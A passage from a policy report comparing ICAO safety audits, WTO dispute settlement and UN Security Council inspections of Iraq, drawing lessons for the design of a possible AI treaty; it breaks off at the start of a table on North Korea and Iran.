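ICAO divides a safety oversight system into eight critical elements. The first five concern whether a state has built the system, and the last three concern whether it works.

| Critical element | What auditors look for |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary legislation | A law that gives the regulator its powers, including access to airlines |
| 2. Operating regulations | Detailed national rules that match ICAO's standards |
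| 3. State system and functions | A regulator with enough money, staff and authority |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Inspectors with suitable experience and training |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors |
| 6. Licensing and certification | Proper checks before an airline or pilot gets approval |
| 7. Surveillance | Continued inspections after approval |
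| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action when an inspector finds a problem |

Auditors work through several hundred standard questions and mark each answer satisfactory or not. The resulting score, called effective implementation, is a simple percentage:

*effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100*

A state with 440 satisfactory answers to 650 applicable questions scores 67.7 per cent, which was also the world average at the end of 2024. The elements with the lowest averages were resolving safety issues, at 57.14 per cent, and surveillance, at 63.07 per cent, which suggests that governments have found it easier to pass aviation laws than to act on what their inspectors find.

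The score counts a missing manual and a failure to ground an unsafe aircraft equally, as one unsatisfactory answer each. It also measures a government's capacity, so a country with careful airlines can still score badly. For urgent cases, ICAO issues a separate warning called a significant safety concern. It does so when a regulator lets an airline or other licence-holder keep operating below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. The state gets a short period to respond before ICAO tells other governments. If the problem continues, ICAO publishes the concern.

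At first, ICAO gave other governments only summaries of its audit results. In 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed that states should consent to public release within two years and that ICAO would name those that had not. The results are now on ICAO's website, where passengers and insurers can look them up.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2017

Thailand had about 30 million foreign visitors in 2015, and new budget airlines were carrying a growing share of them. Its Department of Civil Aviation had not grown to match. When ICAO's auditors visited in January 2015, they found that the department had too few qualified inspectors and had given airlines operating certificates without properly checking that they met international standards. The department also ran many of the country's regional airports, so it was regulating its own operations. ICAO raised a significant safety concern about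 how Thailand certified airlines.

Foreign regulators reacted before the warning became public. In March, Japan stopped Thai airlines from adding flights or changing existing ones, and South Korea imposed similar limits. Airlines had to cancel charter flights they had already sold for the April holidays. NokScoot, a new long-haul budget airline, did not start flying to Tokyo until 2018.

Thailand missed a 90-day deadline to fix the problem, and on 18 June ICAO put a red flag beside the country's name on its website. In December the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Thailand's rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting services to the United States. None was flying there, because Thai Airways had dropped its Los Angeles route in October. The European Union also reviewed Thailand that December but did not ban any of its airlines.

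Thailand's military government used emergency powers to rebuild the regulator. It split up the old department in October 2015, creating a Civil Aviation Authority and giving the airports to a separate body. The new authority hired advisers from Britain's aviation regulator and made every airline that flew abroad reapply for its certificate. On 1 September 2017 it suspended international flights by a dozen airlines that had not finished the process. ICAO sent a team that month to check the work and removed the red flag in October, more than 27 months after posting it.

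The audit found a weak regulator without a crash having to happen first, and the government carried out reforms it had put off for years. But a warning about a regulator restricts every airline it supervises. This is unfair to airlines with good safety records, though it also gives the whole industry a reason to demand a competent regulator.

### Where the pressure came from

ICAO's red flag on Thailand had consequences because Japan, South Korea and the United States controlled access to their own airports and used the audit when deciding what to allow. ICAO itself did not ground any Thai aircraft. The sovereignty that Article 1 affirms limits ICAO's powers, but it also lets each government turn foreign airlines away.

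The United States and the European Union have turned this control into standing systems:

| System | What officials judge | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO audit | A state's oversight of aviation | Published score or warning, with no direct effect on any airline |
| US category rating | A foreign regulator whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to | Under Category 2, existing flights continue with extra checks, but airlines cannot add services and US partners cannot sell seats on their flights under their own codes |
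| EU air safety list | A single airline, or all the airlines that a state certifies | A ban on flying to, from or within the EU |

These systems draw on ICAO's standards, but neither the United States nor the European Union has to follow ICAO's conclusions. The FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had cleared the country. Governments penalized under these systems can fairly complain that regulators of large markets act as both judge and enforcer, and that a small country cannot put the same pressure on the United States. ICAO's audits help a little by giving all regulators a common set of findings and the audited state a defined list of things to fix.

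The pressure also fails when a state has little access left to lose. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia put hundreds of aircraft leased from foreign owners on its own register, although many were still registered in Bermuda. The convention forbids double registration, and ICAO issued a significant safety concern. The warning changed little because Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines, while several other countries kept admitting them.

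### The Council as judge: flight MH17

Audits cover technical questions, and the audited government usually wants to pass. The Council had a much harder case to decide with Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile brought the aircraft down over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board.

Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over the downing of MH17 in March 2022 under Article 84. They relied on Article 3 *bis*, which requires governments to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. States added the article after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Russia took part in the case until June 2024, when its foreign ministry said the Council was "not a suitable place for seeking the truth", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17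 downing* (2024).

On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that the claims were well founded in fact and law. ICAO described this as its Council's first determination on the merits of a dispute between members. The written decision followed on 30 June and, according to *Eleven years since the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (Kingdom of the Netherlands, 2025), ordered the three governments to immediately begin good-faith negotiations on full reparation. That August, Australia and the Netherlands sent Russia two diplomatic notes asking for talks. Russia never replied, according to *Ukraine*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

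Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September 2025. According to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025), Russia's main grounds are that the convention does not apply in armed conflict, that the Council had no competence, that the evidence did not meet the standard of proof, and that the attack is not attributable to Russia. Russia also objects to the procedure and the remedies. The court gave Russia until 29 June 2026 to file its full case, and Australia and the Netherlands until 29 January 2027 to answer.

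In November 2026 Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said that the case had reached the merits and that the Council's decision was frozen, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). Article 86 of the convention does suspend a Council decision during an appeal, unless the decision is about whether an airline is complying with the convention. Russia therefore has no enforceable duty to negotiate under the decision while the court considers the appeal.

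The main legal dispute is about Article 89, which says that "in case of war" the convention does not affect the freedom of action of the states concerned. Russia reads this as excluding all military action from the convention. The Council took the narrower view that force used in line with the UN Charter, or military operations that respect the laws of war, do not breach Article 3 *bis*. Pezzano (2026) goes further in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, arguing that a state that starts an illegal war cannot use that war to escape its treaty duties. Pezzano admits that this argument would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has found that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in July 2014.

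The wording gives some support to Russia's reading, but that reading would remove protection from airliners where they are most likely to be hit by a missile. It is also hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that it was not responsible, although lawyers may make both arguments in case one fails.

Whichever way the court rules, the case shows the problems with having a technical council decide legal disputes. The Council's members are governments, whose representatives can take instructions from their capitals. Russia calls the Council politically biased and under Western control, and complains that members accepted the findings of a criminal investigation run by the Netherlands and its partners without ordering a full inquiry. The complaint about bias has some force because diplomats decided a question of state responsibility for 298 deaths, but the complaint about evidence is weaker because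 Russia walked out while the Council was still hearing the case.

The voting rules can also prevent the Council from deciding a dispute. A decision needs a majority of all Council members, but a member cannot vote in a dispute to which it is a party. Russia has brought its own case against 37 states over airspace closures and aviation sanctions, and *Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that the case may test the Council's ability to approve any decision. On a council of 36, a ruling needs 19 votes. If 18 members are parties, only the other 18 can vote, so the Council cannot rule for either side. A drafter could avoid this by requiring a majority of only the members entitled to vote, or by giving disputes to independent judges.

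Preliminary appeals can add years. In its application to the ICJ (2025), Iran challenges the Council's power to hear a similar case over the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in January 2020. Iran argues that the countries bringing the claim never negotiated in good faith about whether it had breached Article 3 *bis*. The court has to rule on that objection before the Council can safely rule on the merits.

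If Russia loses its appeal and still refuses to negotiate, the convention offers little to use against it. Article 87 is aimed at airlines, and no airline fired the missile. Under Article 88, Russia would lose its vote in the Assembly. It has no Council vote to lose, because it failed to win election in 2022 and 2025 and did not stand in November 2026, according to УНН's *Россия после двух провалов даже не решилась баллотироваться в Совет ИКАО* (2026). So far, the decision is useful as an official finding that other governments can cite. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Joint Investigation Team Member States* (2026) cites it alongside a European Court of Human Rights judgment against Russia.

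### When auditing the regulator is enough

Auditing the regulator was enough in Thailand's case for three reasons. The government wanted safe airlines and had mainly neglected the means of getting them. The auditors could see the failure in staff lists and certification files. Access to foreign markets mattered too much to Thailand for it to ignore the result. Sending ICAO inspectors to every Thai aircraft would have cost far more and left the regulator just as weak.

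An audit is much less useful when the government itself is the offender. Auditing the Russian aviation authority would not have revealed or prevented the attack on MH17, because the people who control missiles do not answer to an aviation regulator. The nuclear and chemical treaties provide for inspections of the sites because a government with an excellent licensing office can still run a secret weapons programme.

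Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to supervise, is harder to detect. Auditors can spot formal capture, such as when one department both runs and licenses airports. They have more difficulty when a regulator has good laws, trained staff and full records but defers to a company on important judgements.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the clearest example of a government doing well in ICAO's audits but failing to catch a dangerous design. The United States had scored far above the world average. But the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft, and it did not fully understand a new flight-control system that could repeatedly push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Other regulators largely relied on the American certificate. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft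 the day after the second crash. The FAA did so two days after China, by which time dozens of other governments had grounded it too.

Foreign control of airspace worked there too, but only after the deaths. A regulator that depends on a company's engineers to explain a new technology is at particular risk, and this is a serious problem for proposals to certify national AI regulators in the same way. Auditors could reduce the risk by repeating the technical work behind a sample of the regulator's approvals, with access to the company's data. But they would then be inspecting sites again, and would face the disputes over secrets and access that auditing a government was meant to avoid.

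## Attaching a trade penalty to a finding: the World Trade Organization

ICAO depends on other governments to turn its findings into pressure, whereas the WTO's treaty itself provides for that pressure, usually in the form of retaliatory tariffs. The United States helped create this system in 1995 and has since done the most to weaken it.

### Why governments gave up their veto

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that preceded the WTO, members decided disputes by a consensus that had to include the accused government. That government could therefore block the creation of a panel to hear the case, the adoption of the panel's report or a request to retaliate. Many governments let cases go ahead, but in the 1980s losing states blocked more reports.

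The United States increasingly acted alone. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs based on its own findings. In 1988, for example, it put 100 per cent duties on some Brazilian goods because Brazil did not protect patents on medicines. Other governments wanted to stop such measures, and the United States wanted rulings that the losing country could not block.

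The negotiations that created the WTO gave both sides what they wanted. Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* forbids members to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules, or to retaliate without permission. These rules came as a package with new agreements on goods, services and intellectual property. The largest traders left the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would have lost trade terms it already had.

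The package also changed how members vote. They meet as the Dispute Settlement Body, which normally takes a decision only if no member present formally objects. The rule is reversed for creating a panel, adopting its report, adopting a report on appeal, and authorising retaliation. Each of these proposals passes unless every member agrees to reject it. Rejection would require the winner's agreement, so approval is practically automatic. The snapback of UN sanctions uses a similar voting rule.

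Because losers could no longer block a bad ruling, negotiators gave them a right to appeal on points of law. The Appellate Body would have seven members, three of whom would hear each case. But members were still appointed under the ordinary consensus rule, so any one government could block an appointment.

### Finding facts without inspectors

The WTO has rarely needed site inspectors because most trade rules concern tariffs, laws and regulations that governments publish, and exporters who lose sales have a strong reason to complain.

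Members must notify the WTO of many of their own measures, including subsidies and new technical regulations. This requirement has the same weakness as ICAO's system of reported differences. A government that reports a subsidy gives its rivals evidence for a case against it, and many subsidy notifications arrive late or never.

Members also review each other's trade policies, every three years for the four largest traders and every five or seven for most of the rest. WTO staff and the government under review each write a report, and other members ask questions. Cambodia's commerce minister, Cham Nimul, called the country's third review, in March 2025, "an excellent opportunity" to present its progress, according to The Star's *WTO sees Cambodia as on the right path* (2025). The reviews are meant to make trade policy more transparent, and the treaty bars members from using them to enforce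 obligations.

Panels have a stronger power under Article 13 of the dispute rules, which lets them seek information from any person or body after telling the government concerned. A member "should respond promptly and fully". In a 1999 case in which Canada had withheld details of aircraft financing, the Appellate Body held that "should" expressed a duty and that a panel could draw an adverse inference from a refusal. A panel still cannot search an office, but a government has less to gain from withholding records if the panel can hold the refusal against it. The drafters of an AI treaty could attach the same consequence to refusing an inspection.

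### A dispute from complaint to penalty

In 2018 the United States put extra duties on ripe olives from Spain, arguing that European farm subsidies gave Spanish producers an unfair advantage. American law required officials to presume that subsidies paid to growers of raw olives passed in full to processors. Spanish exports to the United States fell from $67 million in 2017 to $27 million in 2019, according to Fortune (2021). The European Union brought a case, which went through almost every stage in the rules.

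| Stage | Time limit in the rules | What happened over the olives |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel | Began in January 2019 |
| Panel | Nine months at most from creation to report | Created in June 2019; reported in November 2021 |
| Adoption | 60 days, unless a party appeals | December 2021, with no appeal |
| Time to comply | 15 months as a guideline | Ended on 14 January 2023 |
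| Compliance review | 90 days | Panel ruled against the United States in February 2024 |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days after the time to comply ends | Award on 29 October 2025 |
| Authorised retaliation | Automatic if the winner asks | 19 December 2025 |

If the loser has not complied by the deadline, it can offer compensation, usually lower tariffs on other goods. Compensation is voluntary, and if the two sides do not agree on it within 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate.

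In the olives case, the EU put the harm at $33.5 million a year and the United States put it at no more than $6.15 million, according to the U.S. Trade Representative's *U.S. Opening Statement at the Meeting of the Arbitrator with the Parties* (2025). The amount depended on what the duties would have been if officials had followed the rules. The United States argued that a proper study would still have found that the whole subsidy passed to the processors, which would mean no harm. The arbitrators instead assumed that none of it did, as Kanth (2025) reported for the Third World Network, and awarded $13.64 million a year.

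The case took almost seven years, and the award covers only future harm. A Spanish industry association puts losses since the duties began at €260 million, according to Olive Oil Times, which also reports that American officials have signalled no intention of lifting the duties. When members authorised the retaliation, the United States argued that the EU could apply it only to goods connected with Spain, according to the WTO (2025). A government that expects to lose can therefore keep an illegal policy for years before it faces retaliation, and then dispute how the winner may retaliate.

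### Retaliation must equal the harm

Article 22.4 requires the level of retaliation to be "equivalent" to the harm the breach causes. Arbitrators had to work out that level in the beef hormones dispute. The European Communities, as the EU's trade arm was then called, had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and lost the case because it had not based the ban on a proper assessment of the risks. It then missed the 13 May 1999 deadline to comply. The United States asked to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, while the Europeans' figures came to about $53 million.

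Three WTO arbitrators asked how much American beef Europe would have imported each year if it had lifted the ban on that date. For high-quality beef, a quota limited American and Canadian exports to 11,500 tonnes together. The arbitrators assumed that exporters would fill it, gave the United States 92 per cent, and used a price of $5,342 a tonne. They then subtracted the hormone-free beef that Americans could still sell, which they cut by a quarter because Europe had started testing every shipment:

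*high-quality beef = (11,500 × 0.92 × $5,342) − ($31,804,779 × 0.75) = $32.7 million*

Edible offal, such as liver and tongue, had no quota. The arbitrators started with average exports of 65,568 tonnes a year before the ban and took off 18.4 per cent because Europeans were eating less offal. They again subtracted current sales, and then another 5 per cent for pet food, which the ban did not cover:

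*offal = [(65,568 × 0.816 × $1,689) − ($2,460,759 × 0.75)] × 0.95 = $84.1 million*

The total was $116.8 million a year. The arbitrators refused to add $20.1 million for sales that Americans said they would have gained through advertising, because the link to the ban was too speculative.

The United States could then charge a 100 per cent tariff on goods it chose from a list it had submitted, as long as the trade affected did not exceed the total. The list included Roquefort cheese, truffles, tomatoes and pork. Arbitrators have no power over the choice, so a winning government can pick the producers most likely to lobby for a settlement. In this case a settlement took ten years. In 2009 Europe agreed to admit more hormone-free beef but kept the ban.

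The arbitrators held that nothing in the rules justified countermeasures "of a punitive nature", which leaves some doubt about the purpose of retaliation. Tijmes, in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, finds that WTO adjudicators treat compliance as the general purpose, but give more weight to restoring the balance of trade when they set the amount. The two aims can conflict. If a policy is worth $200 million a year to a government and the retaliation covers $116.8 million of trade, the government may find it cheaper to keep the policy. The real cost is lower still, because exporters can sell some of the goods elsewhere.

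This may be tolerable for beef, where the injured side gets back roughly the trade it lost. It is a poor fit for a safety treaty, because the danger from a hidden weapon or an unsafe machine has no export value from which to calculate a penalty. To deter a breach, a drafter would need a penalty that can exceed the measured harm or one that rises the longer the breach lasts.

### Who can use the right to retaliate

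The largest awards came from a pair of disputes over subsidies to aircraft manufacturers. In 2019 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to retaliate against the EU by up to nearly $7.5 billion a year over aid to Airbus. A year later the EU won the right to impose measures worth nearly $4 billion a year over aid to Boeing (Raja, 2020, *EU can seek $4 billion in retaliation in Boeing dispute, says WTO*). Both awards used a special test in the WTO's subsidies agreement, which requires countermeasures to be "commensurate with the degree and nature of the adverse effects". Arbitrators measured those effects largely by the aircraft sales the rival company had lost.

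The United States put tariffs on European planes, wine and cheese, according to JURIST's *EU can impose tariffs on $4B of US imports in Boeing case* (2020). In a press release, *EU Has No Legal Basis to Impose Aircraft Tariffs* (2020), the US Trade Representative said the EU had no right to respond because the WTO award concerned only a tax break that had since been repealed. The EU imposed its tariffs anyway in November 2020. In June 2021 the two sides agreed to suspend the tariffs for five years. Both had a reason to stop because each could hurt industries the other cared about.

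Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, had no such leverage. In 2003 it challenged American laws that kept its online gambling companies out of the United States, and it won. In March 2007 a compliance panel found that the United States had not complied, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, a consultant's estimate of its lost gambling revenue (ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* describes the request). The arbitrators allowed $21 million, mainly because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only its remote horse-race betting market.

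A country that wins a dispute should normally retaliate in the same sector as the breach. If that would be impractical or ineffective, it can turn to another sector, and in serious cases to another agreement. Antigua imported too few American services to restrict them without harming itself, so the arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013). Antigua could, for instance, have let a local website sell American films without paying the studios. Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, thought this method might give small countries more leverage but would be difficult and costly to run.

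Members gave the final authorisation in January 2013. Antigua had still not used it by June 2014, according to Intellectual Property Watch (2014), and in January 2025 its government said hope of a settlement was fading, according to the Jamaica Observer (2025). American officials had described the plan as piracy. A country with a small economy that depends on American visitors and investment has to consider what it might lose in such a dispute.

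| Dispute | Claimed per year | Awarded per year | Share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beef hormones: United States against Europe | $202 million | $116.8 million | 58% |
| Spanish olives: EU against United States | $33.5 million | $13.64 million | 41% |
| Online gambling: Antigua against United States | $3,443 million | $21 million | 0.6% |

Antigua had the same legal standing as the United States until the enforcement stage, which depended on how much each country bought from the other. An agency with small member states could reduce this problem by letting several states retaliate together or by collecting fines centrally, though WTO members have never agreed to either.

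### How one state stopped the appeals

Appellate Body members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. On 11 December 2019 only one member remained, too few to hear an appeal, and that member's term ended a year later.

A losing state can now block a panel's report by appealing it. Under Article 16.4, WTO members cannot consider the report for adoption until the appeal is complete, and an appeal to a body with no members is never complete. The report therefore never becomes binding, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It gives a losing state almost the same veto that it had under the old GATT, although the text on reverse consensus has not changed.

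The United States complains that the Appellate Body made law. Under the dispute rules, rulings "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations, and in October 2026 the United States listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019 of rulings that it said had done so. It also objected that appeals overran their 90-day limit. Kanth (2025) reports that in September 2025 it tied its refusal to American sovereignty. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) gives the reason that members still had not addressed American "fundamental concerns".

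The complaint has substance. Judges gain power when members cannot block their rulings, and members have found it very hard to overrule a legal interpretation they dislike. But the dispute rules require that vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", which is hard to reconcile with keeping every seat empty until other governments agree to reforms. The United States also weakens its position by using the broken system when it loses. Kanth (2026) reports that in February 2026 it appealed a ruling against tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act to the appeals body, which cannot hear the case because the United States blocks appointments to it.

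On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacant seats on its Appellate Body, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting Brazil asked for a panel on new American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, which followed two investigations under Section 301, the law that the 1995 bargain was meant to restrain. The United States objected, as any member can the first time. If Brazil asks again, reverse consensus will give it a panel, but the United States could block an unfavourable ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

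In 2020 some members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It uses an article of the dispute rules that lets two members agree to arbitration. Participants promise to send appeals between them to three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Members include the EU, China, Japan and Britain. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), issued in March, does not include the United States or India among the governments behind it.

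The arrangement's first award, in December 2022, went mostly against Colombia over duties on frozen fries from Europe, and three years later Colombia told the WTO that it had changed the procedures at fault. But the arrangement cannot bind a state that has not joined. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and treat the arrangement as a stopgap that all members might one day adopt.

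Other responses move back towards unilateral retaliation. The EU in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 passed laws that let them retaliate without WTO permission when a losing state appeals and no appeal judges are available to hear the case. In October 2026 members discussed making panel reports final, which would stop losing states from blocking rulings this way, but changing the dispute rules takes a consensus that includes the United States. Drafters of a new treaty could prevent the problem more easily. They could keep judges in office until successors arrive, let a majority appoint them after a deadline, or make the first ruling binding if nobody can hear an appeal.

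### When a state claims national security

Article XXI of the GATT, now part of the WTO agreements, lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials or to arms and supplies for armed forces, or be taken during a "war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers harmful to those interests.

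For decades governments avoided asking who decides whether a claim of this kind is valid. A WTO panel had to address the question when Ukraine challenged Russian limits on road and rail traffic crossing Russia to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel could not review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the case, agreed with Russia on that point.

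In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could review Russia's security claim. It read "which it considers" as applying to the choice of measure, but treated the existence of an emergency as a fact that judges could check. If states could decide that too, the list of circumstances would not limit them. An emergency meant something like armed conflict, a grave crisis or general instability around a state, not ordinary political or economic disputes. A state could largely define its own security interests, but had to do so in good faith and choose measures with some plausible connection to them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly met the test, and neither side appealed.

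The United States lost under a similar test in December 2022. In 2018 it had put tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that imports threatened industries its defence relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each brought a case. The panels found that a worldwide glut of steel was not an emergency in international relations. The American trade office replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's security decisions and that the tariffs would stay. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals, so the rulings could not become binding.

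The United States bases its legal argument on the words "it considers", and on the claim that three trade specialists in Geneva are in no position to judge threats to a country. The second point is reasonable, but the panels had to decide whether a steel surplus resembled a war, not how serious a threat was. If each state alone can answer even that question, it can escape any obligation by using the right word. The United States replies that an injured member can seek compensation without a ruling that anyone broke the law. The dispute rules already provide for such "non-violation" cases, in which the state may keep its measure but the panel recommends a satisfactory adjustment.

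The security exception would matter more for AI than for steel, since armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same chips and models as companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. When China complained to the WTO that December, the United States replied that national security was not suitable for dispute settlement. If an AI treaty copied Article XXI, a government could call its leading laboratory an essential security interest, withhold records that inspectors requested, and deny that anyone could review the refusal. If the treaty used trade restrictions as a penalty, members that cut off chip exports to a WTO member outside the treaty would probably need the exception to defend themselves, and under the 2019 test they would have to show a military link or a real emergency.

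Leaving a security exception out of the treaty would probably drive away the states with the most advanced AI. For access, the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention are a better model than Article XXI. For penalties, a drafter could build on the non-violation cases. A state could invoke security without having to justify it to judges, but the other members could then withdraw benefits of equal value. The state would therefore lose something by invoking security, though not much if it needs little from the others.

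## Using the UN Security Council to compel inspection or punish refusal

WTO retaliation hurts a state only if it needs trade with the country that won the dispute, and treaty inspectors can enter only states that have accepted them. The UN Security Council can legally override both limits by ordering every UN member to stop trading with a country and by ordering a country to admit inspectors. It used both powers most fully against Iraq in 1991, under a combination of circumstances that has not recurred.

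### From an inspector's finding to a binding order

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and "shall report the non-compliance" to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The article sets no deadline, and the Board decides separately whether to find non-compliance and whether to report it. In Iran's case, the two decisions came almost 15 months apart, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Governments can use the time in between to bargain, with the report as a threat. OPCW members can likewise bring a particularly grave breach to the Council's attention.

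A report to the Security Council does not oblige it to act. Before using Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade bans and asset freezes, or authorise force under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 ranks their Charter obligations above those in any other treaty. The Council needs no further consent from the target state, because every member accepted these articles when it joined the UN.

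A decision needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto. When the Council votes on recommending ways to settle a dispute peacefully, any member that is party to the dispute must abstain. The Charter has no such rule for Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself.

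### Iraq: inspection after a defeat

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq, and early in 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out. In resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, the Council set the terms of a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to let international teams destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its weapon-usable nuclear material. It had 15 days to declare what it held.

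The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created a UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. Iraq formally consented by accepting the terms in writing within days, but it did so while foreign troops were on its territory and its exports were banned.

UNSCOM's inspectors had far broader rights than ordinary treaty inspectors. They could travel anywhere in Iraq without notice, enter any site the commission chose, copy records, take samples and install cameras. Iraq resisted from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with uranium-enrichment equipment.

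The Council responded on 15 August by unanimously adopting resolution 707. It demanded "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the weapons programmes and unrestricted access to any place the inspectors wished to see. Iraq had to stop hiding or moving material, allow inspection flights across the country, and halt all nuclear activity except some medical, agricultural and industrial uses. The next month Iraqi forces held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give back documents they had found about nuclear weapon design.

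UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent. By early 1994 the IAEA had removed the last known weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq. The biological programme took longer to uncover. Iraq denied having made biological weapons, but inspectors found that it had imported far more growth medium, which is used to culture bacteria, than its hospitals needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August, it also admitted loading them into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM destroyed the main factory in 1996.

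### How intelligence work damaged the inspections

UNSCOM had no satellites or agents of its own. It borrowed an American U-2 spy plane, and governments lent it many of its experts and paid their salaries. As Iraq became better at hiding things, the commission began to intercept the communications of the security units it suspected of moving weapons and files. Those units also protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were valuable to any government that wanted to overthrow him.

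In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections for its own eavesdropping, partly through equipment hidden in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system. UNSCOM's leaders reportedly had not known about it. Iraq had been calling the inspectors spies for years, and the reports showed that it was partly right. The spying did not excuse Iraq's concealment, but the reports made UNSCOM much harder for other governments to defend.

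Support in the Council was already failing. In October 1997 Russia, China and France abstained on a resolution that threatened Iraqi officials with travel bans, and within a week Iraq ordered the American inspectors to leave. It stopped cooperating altogether a year later. In December 1998 UNSCOM reported that it could not do its work and withdrew. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days, and inspectors did not return for almost four years.

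In 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. UNMOVIC accepted intelligence from governments but did not give them any. This is a sensible rule for any inspectorate, but inspectors often need a government's intelligence to find a hidden site, and a government may share less if it gets nothing in return.

Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC until the autumn of 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. On 8 November the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, and inspections resumed on 27 November. In under four months inspectors made more than 700 visits and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range. They had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when they left on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion. American investigators later concluded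 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no militarily significant stocks left. The inspections had therefore worked far better than the governments that went to war believed.

### What made Iraq possible

Iraq had lost a war and faced a renewed attack if it refused inspection. All five permanent members of the Security Council voted for resolution 687, including the Soviet Union, which had been Iraq's main arms supplier.

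The third condition was that sanctions on Iraq were already in force and had no end date. Lifting them required a new Council decision, so either the United States or Britain alone could keep them in place by using its veto, which usually protects states from sanctions.

That arrangement also weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate. Under Resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that disarmament was complete. But American officials said publicly that sanctions would stay while Saddam Hussein was in power. A government that expects the same punishment whether or not it complies has little to gain from opening its files. The sanctions also greatly harmed Iraqi civilians, which turned opinion in several countries against the whole effort. A drafter who wants sanctions to produce access should state what will end them, and make that commitment hard for any one government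 to break.

### North Korea and Iran after the IAEA's reports

Neither North Korea nor Iran had lost a war when the IAEA first reported it to the Security Council, and the Council's permanent members disagreed about how hard to press them.

| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
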